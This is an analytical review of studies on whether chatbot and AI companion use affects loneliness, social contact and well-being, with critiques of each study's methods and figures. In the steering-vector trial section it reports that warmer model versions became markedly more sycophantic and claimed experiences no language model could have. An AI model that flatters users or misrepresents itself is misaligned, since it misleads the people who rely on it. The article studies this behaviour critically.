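A common way to analyse repeated surveys is with a pair of equations, simplified here for surveys in February and June:

June loneliness = a × February loneliness + b × February chatbot use

June chatbot use = c × February chatbot use + d × February loneliness

If b is positive, people who used chatbots more in February were lonelier by June than others who had started out equally lonely. If d is positive, lonelier people later used chatbots more than others who had started with the same amount of use. If both are positive, chatbot use and loneliness may each increase the other.

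The equations include people's starting scores because final scores alone can mislead. *Balancing promise and concern in AI therapy*, a critique of a randomized trial, describes a hypothetical participant called Jonny whose loneliness score falls from 32, the maximum, to 22. Jonny is much less lonely than before, but still lonelier than most people. If he also used the chatbot heavily, a comparison of final scores would make his use look harmful. Adjusting for his first score removes most, but not all, of this problem, because a short questionnaire measures loneliness imperfectly.

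With three or more surveys, researchers can also compare people with themselves. *Adolescents' offline meetings with online contacts* describes the method. Applied to chatbots, it estimates each person's usual loneliness and chatbot use, then tests whether someone who uses chatbots more than they usually do is lonelier than usual at the next survey. Lifelong differences between people, such as shyness, don't affect that comparison.

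Following users over months does not rule out causes that change during that time. Suppose a woman's hearing gets worse in January. By February she finds typing to ChatGPT easier than phoning her friends, and by June she has lost touch with them. Her chatbot use increases before her loneliness does, but her hearing loss causes both.

Surveys taken months apart can also miss effects that happen quickly. *The Dynamic and Reciprocal Relationship Between Problematic Internet Use and Loneliness* (2026) followed 753 Finnish adults through six surveys. When their internet use was more of a problem than usual, they were also lonelier than usual, but neither change predicted the other 6 or 12 months later. If chatbots affect people within days, yearly surveys would show use and loneliness rising together, but not which rose first.

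### Loneliness in both directions

The best-known attempt to separate the two directions is *How Does Turning to AI for Companionship Predict Loneliness and Vice Versa?* (2026). Dunigan Folk and Elizabeth Dunn surveyed more than 2,000 adults in Britain, the United States, Canada and Australia four times over a year.

The researchers asked participants how often they had used chatbots for social purposes in the past four months. These purposes included getting advice on life decisions, having regular conversations and seeking company, so the study is relevant to ordinary ChatGPT users as well as people with a companion app. Between 26% and 30% of participants reported some social use in each survey, according to *Turning to chatbots when lonely may exacerbate feelings of loneliness, study finds* (Hedrih, 2026).

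Folk and Dunn's results depended on how they measured loneliness. With a single question about feeling emotionally isolated, people whose social chatbot use increased tended to feel more isolated four months later. Hedrih reports that isolated people also went on to use chatbots more. With a broader measure of social connection, people who felt less connected also went on to use chatbots more, but chatbot use did not significantly predict a later loss of connection.

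Chatbots might affect how people feel without changing how they view their friendships, at least within a year. The broader measure was also more stable, so there was less change for chatbot use to predict. The result from the single question might also be partly due to chance. Folk and Dunn call their analyses exploratory and urge caution, since researchers who try several measures are more likely to find an effect by chance. The study is therefore better evidence that lonely people turn to chatbots, which both measures suggest, than that chatbots make them lonelier.

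Folk and Dunn also checked for some hidden causes by asking about events such as moving house, breaking up, starting a steady relationship and becoming a parent. People tended to feel less connected after a break-up, but they did not use chatbots more. Break-ups are therefore unlikely to explain the link. Worsening hearing still could, as could many other things Folk and Dunn did not ask about.

### People who use Character.AI for company

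Robert Kraut, who studied the Pittsburgh families in the 1990s, is now part of a team studying Character.AI. Their article in *Nature Human Behaviour*, *Interaction with AI Companions and Psychological Well-being* (Zhang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026), covers 1,131 American adults, 237 of whom also donated their chats. The team surveyed participants only once, so the study cannot establish whether their companion use or their level of well-being came first, but it distinguishes between kinds of use.

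Only 11.8% gave companionship as their main reason for using Character.AI, though 51% used words such as "friend" or "partner" to describe their relationship with its chatbots. Those who mainly wanted companionship scored 0.48 lower on a well-being questionnaire, whose six statements covered life satisfaction, good and bad feelings, loneliness, belonging and support. The article reports its coefficients as standardized, but they appear to be in points on the questionnaire's scale from 1 to 7, which would make the difference about half a point.

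Across all users, more intense use went with higher well-being. Zhang and colleagues report that the disadvantage of companionship users was larger at higher intensity. The gap widened because heavy users of other kinds were doing better, while heavy companionship users were about as well off as light ones. Each standard deviation of intensity went with a difference in well-being of 0.30 among people who had other main reasons for use, and of 0.30 − 0.31 = −0.01 among companionship users.

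Greater self-disclosure, or willingness to tell a chatbot personal things, was associated with slightly higher well-being among people who used chatbots mainly for reasons other than companionship (0.08), but with lower well-being among those who used them mainly for companionship (0.08 − 0.38 = −0.30). Neither this result nor the one for intensity was statistically significant when the researchers identified companionship users by how they described their chatbots instead of by their stated main reason.

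Telling friends personal things usually goes with higher well-being. The researchers suspect that confiding in chatbots does people less good because chatbots can't confide in return and may respond badly to emotional conversations (Stanford University, 2026). But people with more troubles also have more to disclose. Of the donated conversations with high self-disclosure, 60.8% involved emotional distress and 18.0% suicidal thoughts. People in that much distress would probably report low well-being whoever they talked to.

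People with smaller social networks disclosed more to Character.AI chatbots and were more likely to use them mainly for companionship, by about three percentage points for each standard deviation decrease in network size. Companionship use did not seem to make up for having few friends, because the link between a small network and low well-being was about the same with or without it.

The article's figures link more intense use to higher well-being, especially among people with small networks, although Stanford University says that intense use in this group went with poor well-being. Each standard deviation of intensity went with well-being 0.36 higher among people whose networks were one standard deviation smaller than average, and 0.14 higher among those whose networks were one standard deviation larger. People with small networks had lower well-being overall.

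### A year later

In their next study, *Living with AI Companions* (2026), Zhang, Zhao and colleagues examined whether heavy users see less of other people. They surveyed 1,182 adult Character.AI users and reached 439 of them again about a year later. They measured engagement by intensity, companionship use and self-disclosure. In the second survey, they also asked how much time per day people had spent in person with others, including family, friends, classmates and co-workers, over the past week.

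They used mediation analysis, which estimates how much of a link between two things passes through a third. Here the proposed chain runs from engagement with chatbots, through less time with people, to lower well-being. The indirect effect is the product of the two links. For intensity, that is:

−0.17 × 0.14 ≈ −0.02

Someone one standard deviation above average in intensity had 0.17 standard deviations less in-person time, which corresponded to well-being about 0.02 standard deviations lower. The table gives the results for all three measures. Its last column shows the link between engagement and well-being after accounting for in-person time.

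| Engagement at follow-up | Link with in-person time | In-person time's link with well-being | Indirect effect | Remaining link with well-being |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Intensity | −0.17 | 0.14 | −0.02 | −0.06 |
| Companionship use | −0.14 | 0.15 | −0.02 | −0.05 |
| Self-disclosure | −0.15 | 0.15 | −0.02 | −0.05 |

These indirect effects are tiny. The spread of answers implies that well-being scores had a standard deviation of about 1.4 points, so an effect of 0.02 is like one person in five or six changing one of their six answers by one step. The links with in-person time are larger, but they can't be converted precisely into minutes because people chose from ranges such as one to two hours.

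Zhang and colleagues conclude that reduced in-person time mainly explains the link between engagement and well-being, but the table doesn't support "mainly". In-person time accounts for roughly 0.02 of the total of 0.08 for intensity, and for no more than about a third of the link for any measure. The remaining links were not statistically significant, but that doesn't show they are zero, and each is more than twice the size of the part explained by in-person time.

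A more serious problem is that the study cannot establish the order of events, because the measures of all three parts of the proposed chain come from the second of its two surveys. The researchers adjusted for people's earlier well-being and engagement when predicting later well-being, but they had no earlier measure of in-person time, so they could not tell whether anyone's in-person time had fallen.

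Suppose a man loses his office job between the surveys. He no longer sees his colleagues, feels worse, and spends his free afternoons on Character.AI. In the analysis, his data would look the same as those of someone who neglected his friends for a chatbot. Mediation analysis would produce an indirect effect in either case because it assumes the direction of each link.

Other results from the study also leave it unclear whether chatbot use or low well-being came first. Engagement in the first survey had no significant direct link with well-being a year later, after accounting for earlier well-being and engagement in the second survey. The researchers then simulated engagement at points between the surveys by blending each person's two scores. The link with later well-being stayed negative throughout, but it weakened as they gave more weight to the first score. This could mean that recent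 use lowers well-being, or that people use chatbots more when they already feel low.

Nearly 63% of the original participants did not take the second survey. Most of them were no longer active on Prolific, the paid-survey website where they had been recruited, possibly for reasons unrelated to chatbots. But the people who returned had used Character.AI less intensely and had lower well-being at the start than those who didn't. Average life satisfaction was 4.99 in the first survey and 4.41 in the second, a misleading comparison because many of the happier people had left. The researchers adjusted for each person's estimated chance of returning, which helps only with differences they had measured.

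Character.AI users also differ from most people who use ChatGPT to write letters or look up recipes. The study included only people who had used the site for over a month and talked to at least three of its characters.

The study's findings on how people's use changed are more relevant to general assistants. Among the 331 people who were still using chatbots, 173 had described their relationship with them in terms of companionship in the first survey, and 217 did so in the second. People who used Character.AI more intensely at the start tended to use it more for company and disclose more a year later. This fits the critics' expectation that people drift from practical to personal use, whereas Anthropic found that long-standing Claude users had slightly fewer personal conversations. But the comparison between surveys leaves out the 108 people who had stopped using chatbots, about a quarter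 of those who returned for the second survey.

People who already have an AI companion may quickly come to see other chatbots the same way. In *How AI Companionship Develops*, Hwang, Li and colleagues (2025) had 110 companion users talk to a generic chatbot once a week for four weeks. From the third week, the users' views of it grew closer to their views of their own companions. The study did not test whether they became lonelier or saw less of their friends.

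*Mental Health Impacts of AI Companions* (2025) used Reddit posts to compare people who used companions such as Replika with users of general chatbots, users of voice assistants, and people who didn't post about AI. Over two years, companions seemed to comfort users in the short term but could draw them away from important human relationships, according to HIIT's *AI companions can comfort lonely users but may deepen distress over time*. Talayeh Aledavood, one of the researchers, told Aalto University that the effects depend heavily on context.

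Reddit posts are useful because people wrote them at the time, without a researcher asking. However, people choose whether to join a Replika forum, and they may write more about loneliness there because other members do.

### Studies that found a benefit

In some studies that follow people over time, users become less lonely, but not all of these studies can show that the technology is the reason. In *Therapeutic Potential of Social Chatbots in Alleviating Loneliness and Social Anxiety*, users of the chatbot Luda Lee seemed to become less lonely and less socially anxious, but the study had no comparison group, so they might have improved anyway. People often join such studies when they feel particularly bad, and many would feel better a few weeks later whatever they did.

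*The relationships between social internet use, social contact, and loneliness* has a stronger design. It followed 1,923 Dutch people aged 55 and over through four surveys and compared each person's answers over time. More social use of the internet predicted slightly less loneliness later (−0.07), but the number of people they were regularly in touch with did not explain the link. They were using the internet to reach other people, so the result offers little reassurance about talking to a chatbot.

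*Perceived support from AI chatbots and loneliness among higher vocational college students* (Hu, 2026) reports the most relevant positive result. Hu surveyed 1,200 Chinese students three times, about eight weeks apart. The students used general assistants such as ChatGPT, Doubao and DeepSeek for an average of 38.5 minutes a day. Students who felt more supported by AI in the second survey were less lonely in the third (−0.17), after adjusting for earlier loneliness, social anxiety and depression. Between the first and second surveys, the link was much weaker and not statistically significant.

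Hu measured how supported students felt, whereas the Character.AI studies measured how much people used chatbots, what they used them for and how much they confided in them. A student could feel well supported after asking ChatGPT one useful question, or feel no better after talking to it all night, so Hu's positive result may reflect good experiences with an assistant more than heavy use.

Feeling supported by AI also predicted greater social anxiety at the next survey, by about 0.16 both times, and social anxiety predicted more loneliness. Students may have become more anxious because they were getting less practice with people, or those who were becoming anxious may have found an assistant's support especially welcome. Hu did not measure how much time students spent with others, so the study cannot show that assistants replaced that time.

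There are also reasons to be cautious about the benefit. The estimate was only −0.09 before the full set of adjustments, and the model that compares people with themselves over time did not produce a stable result. Some of the reported figures are also hard to reconcile. Average depression scores barely changed between the second and third surveys (12.39 and 12.45), with a similar spread, yet the reported share of students above the screening threshold rose from 55% to 73%.

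If the result holds up, the students who benefited were those who had felt well supported by family and friends at the start. Support from AI predicted less loneliness later for them, but made no significant difference for students who had felt poorly supported. The early internet similarly seemed to do more for extraverts than for introverts. In Guangzhou, by contrast, AI company had its strongest link with lower loneliness among older people who had the least human contact.

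## Experiments that gave people a chatbot to talk to

Even when researchers repeat a survey, something else may have changed in users' lives between rounds. Experiments avoid this problem by randomly assigning who talks to a chatbot, but their results depend heavily on what the comparison group does instead. The same chatbot might help a lonely student more than an empty evening would, but less than a classmate would. Researchers have compared chatbots with videos, diaries, word games, strangers, other chatbots and ordinary life, which explains a lot of the apparent disagreement between their trials. Nearly all of these trials assigned people to have conversations rather than get errands done, so they mainly provide evidence about affective use.

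### Relief after a conversation

De Freitas, Uguralp and colleagues (2024), in *AI Companions Reduce Loneliness*, asked people how lonely they felt before and after a short session. Some talked to an AI companion, while others talked to another person, watched YouTube videos or did nothing. Another group talked to the chatbot but believed it was a human, which let the researchers separate the effect of the conversation from the effect of knowing it was with a machine.

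Loneliness fell about as much after talking to an AI companion as after talking to a person, and more than after watching videos. People benefited more than they had expected.

The researchers also compared different versions of the chatbot. A deliberately useless one had no effect on loneliness, according to the business school's magazine, Knowledge at Wharton, and one that was helpful but showed no empathy reduced it slightly. A version that was helpful, empathetic and upbeat reduced it most, after a single 15-minute conversation. De Freitas and colleagues attribute the benefit mostly to "feeling heard", the sense that someone has understood you and responded with attention and respect. They meant the version without empathy to represent an ordinary AI assistant, but ChatGPT and Claude can now sound very sympathetic, so the result tells us more about the effect of tone than about the type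 of product.

Participants who rate their loneliness twice within half an hour can guess that the researchers hope to see it fall. De Freitas and colleagues therefore ran another experiment in which they asked about loneliness only after the chat, and the benefit was still there.

They also had people talk to a companion every day for a week. In 2024 they wrote that it "consistently reduces loneliness over the course of a week". *AI Companions Reduce Loneliness* (2026), the version published in the *Journal of Consumer Research*, makes the much more modest claim of "momentary reductions in loneliness after use". People felt less lonely after each conversation than before it, but they did not necessarily start the seventh day less lonely than the first.

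### A classmate, a chatbot or a diary

Li, Folk and colleagues (2026) looked for a lasting effect in *Is a Random Human Peer Better Than a Highly Supportive Chatbot*, a trial at the University of British Columbia. They recruited 296 students in their first semester, when many have left old friends and not yet made new ones. The senior researcher, Elizabeth Dunn, also worked on the experiments with phones and baristas and on the year-long survey of chatbot users.

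For two weeks, some students texted a chatbot called Sam, which the researchers had instructed to listen actively, validate feelings and behave like a caring friend. Others texted a randomly chosen first-year student. The rest wrote one sentence a day about their lives. Students in both texting groups had to send at least one meaningful message a day and averaged eight to ten.

Loneliness fell by about 9% among students who texted another student, and by about 2% among both chatbot users and diary writers, according to 404 Media's *Texting a Random Stranger Better for Loneliness Than Talking to a Chatbot*. If the researchers used the 20-statement UCLA scale, a student who answered "rarely" to every statement would have started with 40 points. A 9% fall would then mean lowering three or four answers by one step.

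That scale also includes questions about having people to turn to, so part of the difference may reflect only that one group now knew somebody new, though knowing somebody new is a good remedy for loneliness.

The chatbot's messages contained more empathy than the students' messages did, but Petrova (2026) reports in *Texting a stranger works better to fight loneliness* that students expressed much less empathy towards Sam than towards each other. Li suspects that people need to give support as well as receive it. This is plausible but untested, because the researchers didn't vary how much support students gave. A simpler explanation is that another student can invite you to a study group. A third of the human pairs exchanged contact details at the end, and over the following week they were more than twice as likely as chatbot users to keep talking, according to Metko's summary of the study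 in the newsletter BrainPost.

The comparison slightly favored the human pairs, because they had met briefly in the laboratory before they started texting. Sam ran on GPT-4o mini, a small model that is now well out of date. Most of the students weren't very lonely at the start, and with 296 people split between three groups, the researchers could easily have missed a small benefit from the chatbot. *A random human peer is better than a highly supportive chatbot* (Li, 2025), the thesis based on the same experiment, describes the chatbot's benefits as smaller than those of a human peer, which is a safer conclusion than that it had none.

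A university is also full of people the same age who are looking for friends. Dunn acknowledges in UBC's *Texting with a stranger beats a chatbot at easing loneliness* that AI companions might be valuable to more isolated people, such as some older adults. Nearly 1,000 older people used a chatbot in a New York pilot programme that reported a decline in loneliness, though a decline alone would not prove that the chatbot caused it.

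The result suggests that students are worse off texting a chatbot instead of a classmate. For a student who would otherwise have spent the time alone, the diary is the more relevant comparison. The chatbot did no worse than the diary on loneliness and left students in a less negative mood.

### Replika or Wordle

In *A Longitudinal Randomized Control Study of Companion Chatbot Use*, Guingrich and Graziano (2025) assigned 183 people to either chat with the chatbot Replika or play *New York Times* word games such as Wordle for at least ten minutes a day for 21 days. Both activities involve typing alone at a screen, so the comparison removes the effect of having a new daily routine. Participants sent in screenshots as proof that they had done the activity.

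The 155 people who completed the study showed no significant difference between groups in loneliness or in social health, a questionnaire about belonging and satisfaction with relationships. But the study was too small to reliably detect small effects. With 78 people in one group and 77 in the other, a simple comparison has an 80% chance of detecting a difference of about 0.45 standard deviations, but would usually miss one of 0.10, the size of the effect on loneliness in the deactivation experiment. The researchers had also asked participants not to tell Replika anything sensitive, which may have made the conversations more superficial.

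One difference was that, after one week and again after two, Replika users were more likely to agree with statements such as "I want or need company right now". They averaged about 1.9 on a scale from 1 to 5, compared with about 1.5 among the word-game players, but the difference had disappeared by the final day. Guingrich and Graziano interpret this as a greater desire to connect with other people. If they are right, it counts against the fear that chatbots satisfy people's desire for company. But the statements don't mention other people, and someone who agrees with them might just be feeling worse.

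Participants who thought of Replika as more humanlike also thought it had affected their relationships more, mostly for the better. Yet they did not score higher on social health, so they may have been mistaken about the benefit. Chance did not decide who saw Replika as humanlike, either. Those who did tended to be people who had wanted company more at the start. (Some participants attributed minds to the word games as well, and they too tended to report greater effects on their social lives.)

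Four weeks after the study, only 14 of the 65 Replika users who responded had kept using the app, compared with 40 of the 65 word-game players. This is good evidence that most people who try Replika don't get hooked on it. It is weaker evidence about people who seek out a companion app themselves, because a trial that assigns people to use Replika will mostly include people who had never wanted it.

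Guingrich and Graziano also describe a five-week trial of more general chatbots, in which Chandra and colleagues asked 89 people to have personal conversations with ChatGPT, Gemini, Copilot or Pi for ten minutes a day, while 60 others used AI as they normally would. The first group became more attached to their chatbots but not more dependent on them. They also increasingly reported that they liked spending time with people, though this doesn't show that they spent more time with them.

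### Voices and topics

Fang, Liu and colleagues (2025), from the MIT Media Lab and OpenAI, studied whether the kind of conversation matters. In *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use*, they had 981 people use ChatGPT for at least five minutes a day for four weeks. The study had nine groups, each combining one of three formats (typing, speaking to a neutral voice or speaking to a more engaging one) with one of three kinds of topic (personal, impersonal or whatever participants liked).

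The assigned format and topic made no significant difference to loneliness, socialising with people, emotional dependence or problematic use of the chatbot. In an earlier version of the paper, which 404 Media quotes, some kinds of use "initially appeared beneficial in mitigating loneliness".

In a randomized trial, people who chose to spend longer with ChatGPT each day were lonelier, socialised less and were more dependent on it. These findings are correlations, because the researchers randomized how people talked to ChatGPT and what they talked about, but not how long they spent with it.

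All nine groups used a chatbot, so Fang and colleagues could not measure the effect of having one. On average, participants became slightly less lonely over the four weeks and socialised slightly less. Either change might have happened without a chatbot, perhaps because of the weather or the time of year.

### Making a chatbot warmer or colder

Fang's participants all used versions of the same commercial product. Kirk and colleagues, based mainly at Oxford University and the UK AI Security Institute, changed the language model itself to control how strongly its responses encouraged users to form a relationship with it.

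A language model turns text into long lists of numbers, which pass through a series of layers before it produces a reply. The researchers looked for one fixed list, called a steering vector, that would make replies friendlier when added to the model's own numbers at a particular layer. They used nearly 16,000 training examples, each containing one reply that sought a relationship and one that avoided it. Software adjusted the vector until adding it made the first kind of reply more likely and subtracting it made the second kind more likely.

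Kirk and colleagues made five versions of the model by subtracting the whole list, subtracting half of it, leaving the model alone, adding half, or adding the whole list. They numbered the versions from −1 (cold and formal) to +1 (very warm). The warmer versions joked, expressed simulated emotions, took an interest in the user, and sometimes claimed to have had experiences that no language model could have.

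The researchers steered the model instead of instructing it to be friendly, because participants could have told an instructed model to stop. In simulations, requests for a different style moved the behaviour of instructed models by about four points on a 10-point scale, but moved that of the steered model by less than a quarter of a point. A preliminary study with 297 people confirmed that each step up the scale felt warmer and that the replies still made sense.

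Making the model warmer also made it more sycophantic. On a standard test, its rate of sycophancy rose from 37% to 89% as the warmth setting increased from −1.5 to +1.5, a slightly wider range than in the main trial. This makes the results harder to interpret, because someone who became attached to a warm version may have been responding to its friendliness or to its habit of agreeing with them.

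The main trial included 2,028 British adults selected to match the population by age, gender and race. They talked with a chatbot for five to ten minutes every weekday for four weeks, and almost 90% completed the trial. The researchers randomly assigned which version of the chatbot each person used, whether they discussed emotional and personal matters or debated government policy, and whether the chatbot remembered previous conversations. The chatbot's memory made little difference. A separate group of 1,506 people had only one session with the chatbot and answered follow-up questions about a month later.

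Over the month, people rated the warm versions (those above zero) 7.4 points more engaging and 5.4 points more likeable than the cold ones on a scale from 0 to 100, but no more helpful. The half-strength version was the most popular, while the warmest put some people off. Kirk and colleagues also tested 100 commercial and open models on the same kind of prompts. The typical model from 2025 scored about 0.28, closer to the most popular setting than to any other.

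The appeal of the warm versions faded. In the first conversation, they were 11 points more engaging than the cold ones. After that, ratings of the warm versions fell by 0.17 points per conversation and ratings of the cold ones rose by 0.19, so by the twentieth conversation the gap was:

11 − 19 × (0.17 + 0.19) ≈ 4 points

A developer who trains a chatbot on people's reactions to single conversations would therefore overestimate how much they will enjoy a warm chatbot after a month.

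### Liking and wanting

Researchers who study addiction distinguish between liking something, which is the pleasure it gives, and wanting it, which is the urge to seek it out or carry on. The two usually go together, but someone can keep picking up her phone even though she no longer enjoys anything on it. Kirk and colleagues thought the same might happen with chatbots.

The researchers measured liking by how engaging and likeable people found the chatbot. Their main measure of wanting was separation distress. Every Friday, participants rated their agreement with the statement "I feel sad that my conversations with the AI are finished this week". Agreement was 6 points higher out of 100 with warm versions than with cold ones. It rose by about 2 points a week on average, and somewhat faster with the warmer versions. Meanwhile, participants felt less and less understood by the chatbot.

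Over the weeks, users of the warm versions enjoyed them less but became sadder about stopping. Their sadness rose mainly in the last week, when the conversations were about to end for good. Attachment could explain this, but so could the end of a paid study that 93% of participants said they had enjoyed. Users of the cold versions also grew sadder.

To avoid relying only on questionnaires, the researchers told participants at the end that the servers would shut down. People could then leave or say goodbye to the chatbot, which took extra time without extra pay. Roughly 44% said goodbye after a month of conversations, compared with 28% after a single session, so the odds were about twice as high. But participants were not randomly assigned to the two studies. Warm versions as a group did not get significantly more goodbyes than cold ones. The coldest version got surprisingly many, and about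 one in six of the people who said goodbye to it felt worse about it afterwards.

Using a warm version for a month also made people more likely, by about 6 points out of 100, to expect to seek AI companionship in the future. Discussing emotional topics had a similar effect. A single session did not significantly change what people expected a month later.

Liking and wanting the chatbot both rose for 45% of participants and both fell for 18%. Another 23% wanted the chatbot more while liking it less, which Kirk and colleagues regard as a sign of dependency. About one more person in every 11 showed this pattern among those who discussed emotional matters with a warm version than among those who debated policy with a cold one. These categories depend only on whether someone's scores went up or down, not on how far. The 23% therefore includes people whose enjoyment slipped by a point or two, and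 it does not mean that nearly a quarter of participants were becoming addicted.

After a month, people who talked to a warm chatbot had about the same emotional and social health as people who talked to a cold one. The difference was 0.00 standard deviations for emotional health, which combined wellbeing, depression and anxiety, and 0.04 for social health, which combined loneliness and social connection. The margins of error were about 0.05 and 0.06, so the trial was large enough to rule out all but very small differences between the two versions. Because both groups talked to a chatbot, the comparison can't show whether using any chatbot makes people lonelier or happier.

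The topic of conversation mattered slightly more than warmth. People who discussed emotional matters ended the month with emotional health 0.06 standard deviations lower than people who debated policy. Compared with the single-session group, the debaters did slightly better (0.09) and those who discussed their feelings did about the same (0.01). Kirk and colleagues suggest that emotional conversations may have been a missed opportunity rather than directly harmful. The comparison with the single-session group was not randomized, though, and the interval they report for the debaters, 0.08 to 0.25, is hard to reconcile with an estimate of 0.09.

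### Why an hour's relief may not last

De Freitas and colleagues found that chatbots reduce loneliness, while Li and colleagues found no lasting benefit and Kirk and colleagues found that a warmer chatbot was no better than a colder one. Different chatbots or participants probably don't fully explain these results, because short-term benefits without lasting ones also appear within single trials. Li's students were in a less negative mood after talking to Sam, but two weeks later they were no less lonely than the diary writers. In Kirk's trial, warm versions improved people's mood by 2.5 points more than cold ones immediately after a conversation, but this advantage shrank over the month, and warmth made no difference to people's health scores at the end.

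The results are compatible because the researchers asked about different periods. For example, a woman's loneliness might be 50 out of 100 every evening, drop to 40 for two hours after she talks to a chatbot, and then go back up. If researchers ask her before and after each conversation, they will find a 10-point improvement every day, but if they ask her after a month how lonely she generally is, she will still answer 50. Even her average over all 16 waking hours would fall by only 10 × 2/16 = 1.25 points.

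A pleasant conversation with a chatbot can distract a lonely person from the relationships she lacks without helping her meet anyone. Dunigan Folk, who worked on both Li's trial and the year-long survey, told 404 Media that chatbots may be "social junk food", which feels good at the time but doesn't nourish people as human relationships do. The comparison may be too harsh, because junk food spoils the appetite, whereas Guingrich and Graziano's Replika users seemed to want company more than the word-game players did, at least for a while. Talking to a chatbot is also worthwhile if it makes a bad evening easier for someone who would otherwise have spent that time alone.

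### Dinners alone

Two hours with a chatbot would be more concerning if they replaced an evening with friends. To find out whether this happens, researchers have to measure people's contact with others, and few of these trials measured it well. De Freitas wrote in To Vima that nobody yet knew whether companion apps would isolate people from their real-world relationships.

*Do Personal AI Conversations Reduce Loneliness?* (Fréget, Reshef and Senik, 2026) reports the trial that measured contact most directly, which took place in France. The researchers asked half of the participants to have at least one personal conversation a day for 28 days with an AI tool of their choice, such as ChatGPT. The other half carried on as usual. *Talking to a bot might feel good in the moment* (Osmonbekov, 2026) gives the number of participants as 12,365.

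*Generative AI Use and Well-Being* (Fréget, Reshef and Senik, 2026) set out the possible results beforehand. Talking to AI might help people sort out their feelings and give them more energy for friends and family, or it might encourage them to dwell on their problems and become an easy substitute for company. To tell these apart, the researchers planned to ask people how many lunches and dinners they had eaten alone in the past week, and how many times they had met friends or relatives from outside their household.

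People who talked to the chatbot became lonelier, less satisfied with their lives and more depressed than the other participants, and they ate more dinners alone. Osmonbekov adds that they spent less time in person with friends and family, even though they generally found the conversations pleasant.

| Trial | Measure of contact with people | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Li and colleagues | Whether assigned partners exchanged contact details | A third of human pairs did |
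| Guingrich and Graziano | Participants' own view of the effect on their relationships | No significant difference between Replika and word games |
| Fang and colleagues | Self-reported socialising | No significant difference between assigned kinds of use, but heavier users socialised less |
| Kirk and colleagues | Social connection, combined with loneliness in one score | No significant difference between warm and cold versions |
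| Fréget and colleagues | Meals alone and meetings with friends or relatives | More dinners alone and less time with friends and family |

The French trial is the strongest evidence here that talking to an assistant can displace people, because it used ordinary products, had a comparison group without an assigned chatbot, and asked about specific events that people can remember. The effect may still have been small. Fréget and colleagues calculated in advance that even 8,000 participants would be enough to detect a difference as small as 0.06 standard deviations. If the number of dinners people eat alone each week has a standard deviation of 2.5, that difference is 0.15 dinners, or one more solitary dinner a week for about one person in seven.

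It is also unclear how much of the harm came from AI. The comparison group had no new daily task, while the others had to talk to ChatGPT about their experiences, feelings and worries every day for four weeks. Doing that might make some people gloomy even if they used a diary or talked to another person instead. Fréget himself told Fortune that an AI conversation may "reinforce grievances or prolong rumination", leaving someone less inclined to go out or call a friend. Kirk's finding that emotional conversations did slightly less for people than political ones fits this explanation. A third group that wrote about their feelings every day, as Li's students wrote about their days, would have shown whether people stayed at home because of the chatbot or because of the brooding.

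## The experiment that took assistants away

Most people use ChatGPT for tasks, and few have a personal conversation with it every day, as the French participants did. Dora Zhao and colleagues wanted to know whether using it for tasks also affects people's social lives, so they took assistants away from people who already used them regularly. Zhao, the lead researcher, says in Dolan's *A two-week break from ChatGPT reduces loneliness and boosts in-person socializing* (2026) that a break seemed well suited to studying sustained use. It also avoids the need to recruit people who have never used AI, who are getting harder to find.

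However, stopping may not reverse the effects of starting. If a woman gives up ChatGPT after three years, the friends she stopped calling may be used to not hearing from her. A deactivation experiment could then find little change even if the assistant had led her to spend much less time with other people.

### Two weeks or one day

The researchers screened 7,900 American ChatGPT users on Prolific, and 1,250 met their criteria. Participants had to use ChatGPT as their main assistant for at least 15 minutes a day, have used it for at least a month, browse mainly in Chrome, and be willing to go without AI for $40 a week. Of the 625 who took part, 306 gave up assistants for 14 days and 319 for one day. The researchers assigned people to the two groups at random, while balancing the groups by how heavily and how long they had used ChatGPT.

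The one-day break is meant to make the comparison fairer, an idea from *The Effect of Deactivating Facebook and Instagram on Users’ Emotional State* (Allcott, Gentzkow and colleagues, 2025). People who gave up nothing would probably guess that they were the comparison group, and might answer differently or lose interest. With a short break, everyone gives something up, and the groups differ only in how long they do it and how much they earn. In the ChatGPT trial, the bonus for keeping to the break was $80 for two weeks and $5.71 for one day. Both groups could also earn $22.25 for completing the surveys.

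Participants installed a browser extension that blocked 36 web addresses of AI services. It also checked the recent chats on their ChatGPT accounts, so it could detect messages sent from a phone. It didn't check other assistants this way, so a participant could have used Gemini on a phone and kept the bonus by not reporting it. Among those who completed the final survey, 81% of the two-week group kept to the break completely, compared with 92% of the one-day group. The main results include people who didn't fully keep to the break, so the effect of a complete break may be slightly larger.

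The experiment mostly tested practical uses of AI. Productivity was the most frequent purpose for 84% of participants, and only 3.2% of the topics in their past chats concerned relationships or personal reflection. But about four in five had used AI for social purposes at some point, and the break stopped that use too, so some of the effect could come from losing a small number of personal conversations. The 126 people who had never used AI socially would provide a cleaner test, but that group is too small to reliably detect an effect of 0.10 standard deviations.

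### More company, but no better mood

The table compares how the two groups changed. A positive number means that the outcome rose more, or fell less, in the two-week group.

| Outcome | Difference in standard deviations | p-value |
|---|---|---|
| Loneliness | −0.10 | 0.028 |
| In-person interaction | 0.18 | 0.019 |
| Social support | 0.10 | 0.015 |
| Satisfaction with social interactions | 0.14 | 0.053 |
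| Number of interactions, from daily surveys | 0.15 | 0.007 |
| Time spent socializing, from daily surveys | 0.13 | 0.077 |
| Time spent working, from daily surveys | −0.05 | 0.576 |
| Loneliness two weeks after the trial | −0.16 | 0.016 |

People who gave up assistants for two weeks saw other people more and felt better supported and less lonely. The p-value for loneliness implies that the effect could be anywhere from 0.01, which is negligible, to 0.19. Mood, general psychological well-being and working time did not change significantly. The Jerusalem Post's *Taking a two-week break from ChatGPT reduces loneliness in users, study shows* notes that the working-time result does not establish whether people got as much done.

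The summary at the start of the paper states that deactivation significantly increased the time people spent socializing. Averaged over the fortnight, the difference was not statistically significant. What did reach significance was the growth of the gap between the groups, by 0.024 standard deviations a day. If it grew in a straight line, the gap on the first and last days would have been:

First day: 0.13 − 6.5 × 0.024 ≈ −0.03

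Last day: 0.13 + 6.5 × 0.024 ≈ 0.29

That pattern makes sense if people need time to get back into the habit of asking one another for things. A longer break might then have a larger effect, unless the novelty wore off.

At the end, the researchers asked the two-week group how their social interactions had changed. Improvements came up in 42% of the answers, little or no change in another 42%, and worse or mixed experiences in 9%. The figure for improvements would mean more alongside answers from the one-day group, because some people in that group might also have said their social lives had improved.

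The 7.7% who described turning to people instead of AI were at most about 20 participants, since 263 finished the two weeks. More (18.8%) described seeking out company in general, for instance by staying longer in a conversation. Others mentioned having more free time or fewer distractions (9.2%), or feeling more present when they talked to people (8.5%). These answers give some support to the theory that assistants remove small exchanges, such as a call about a recipe, but few participants described this happening.

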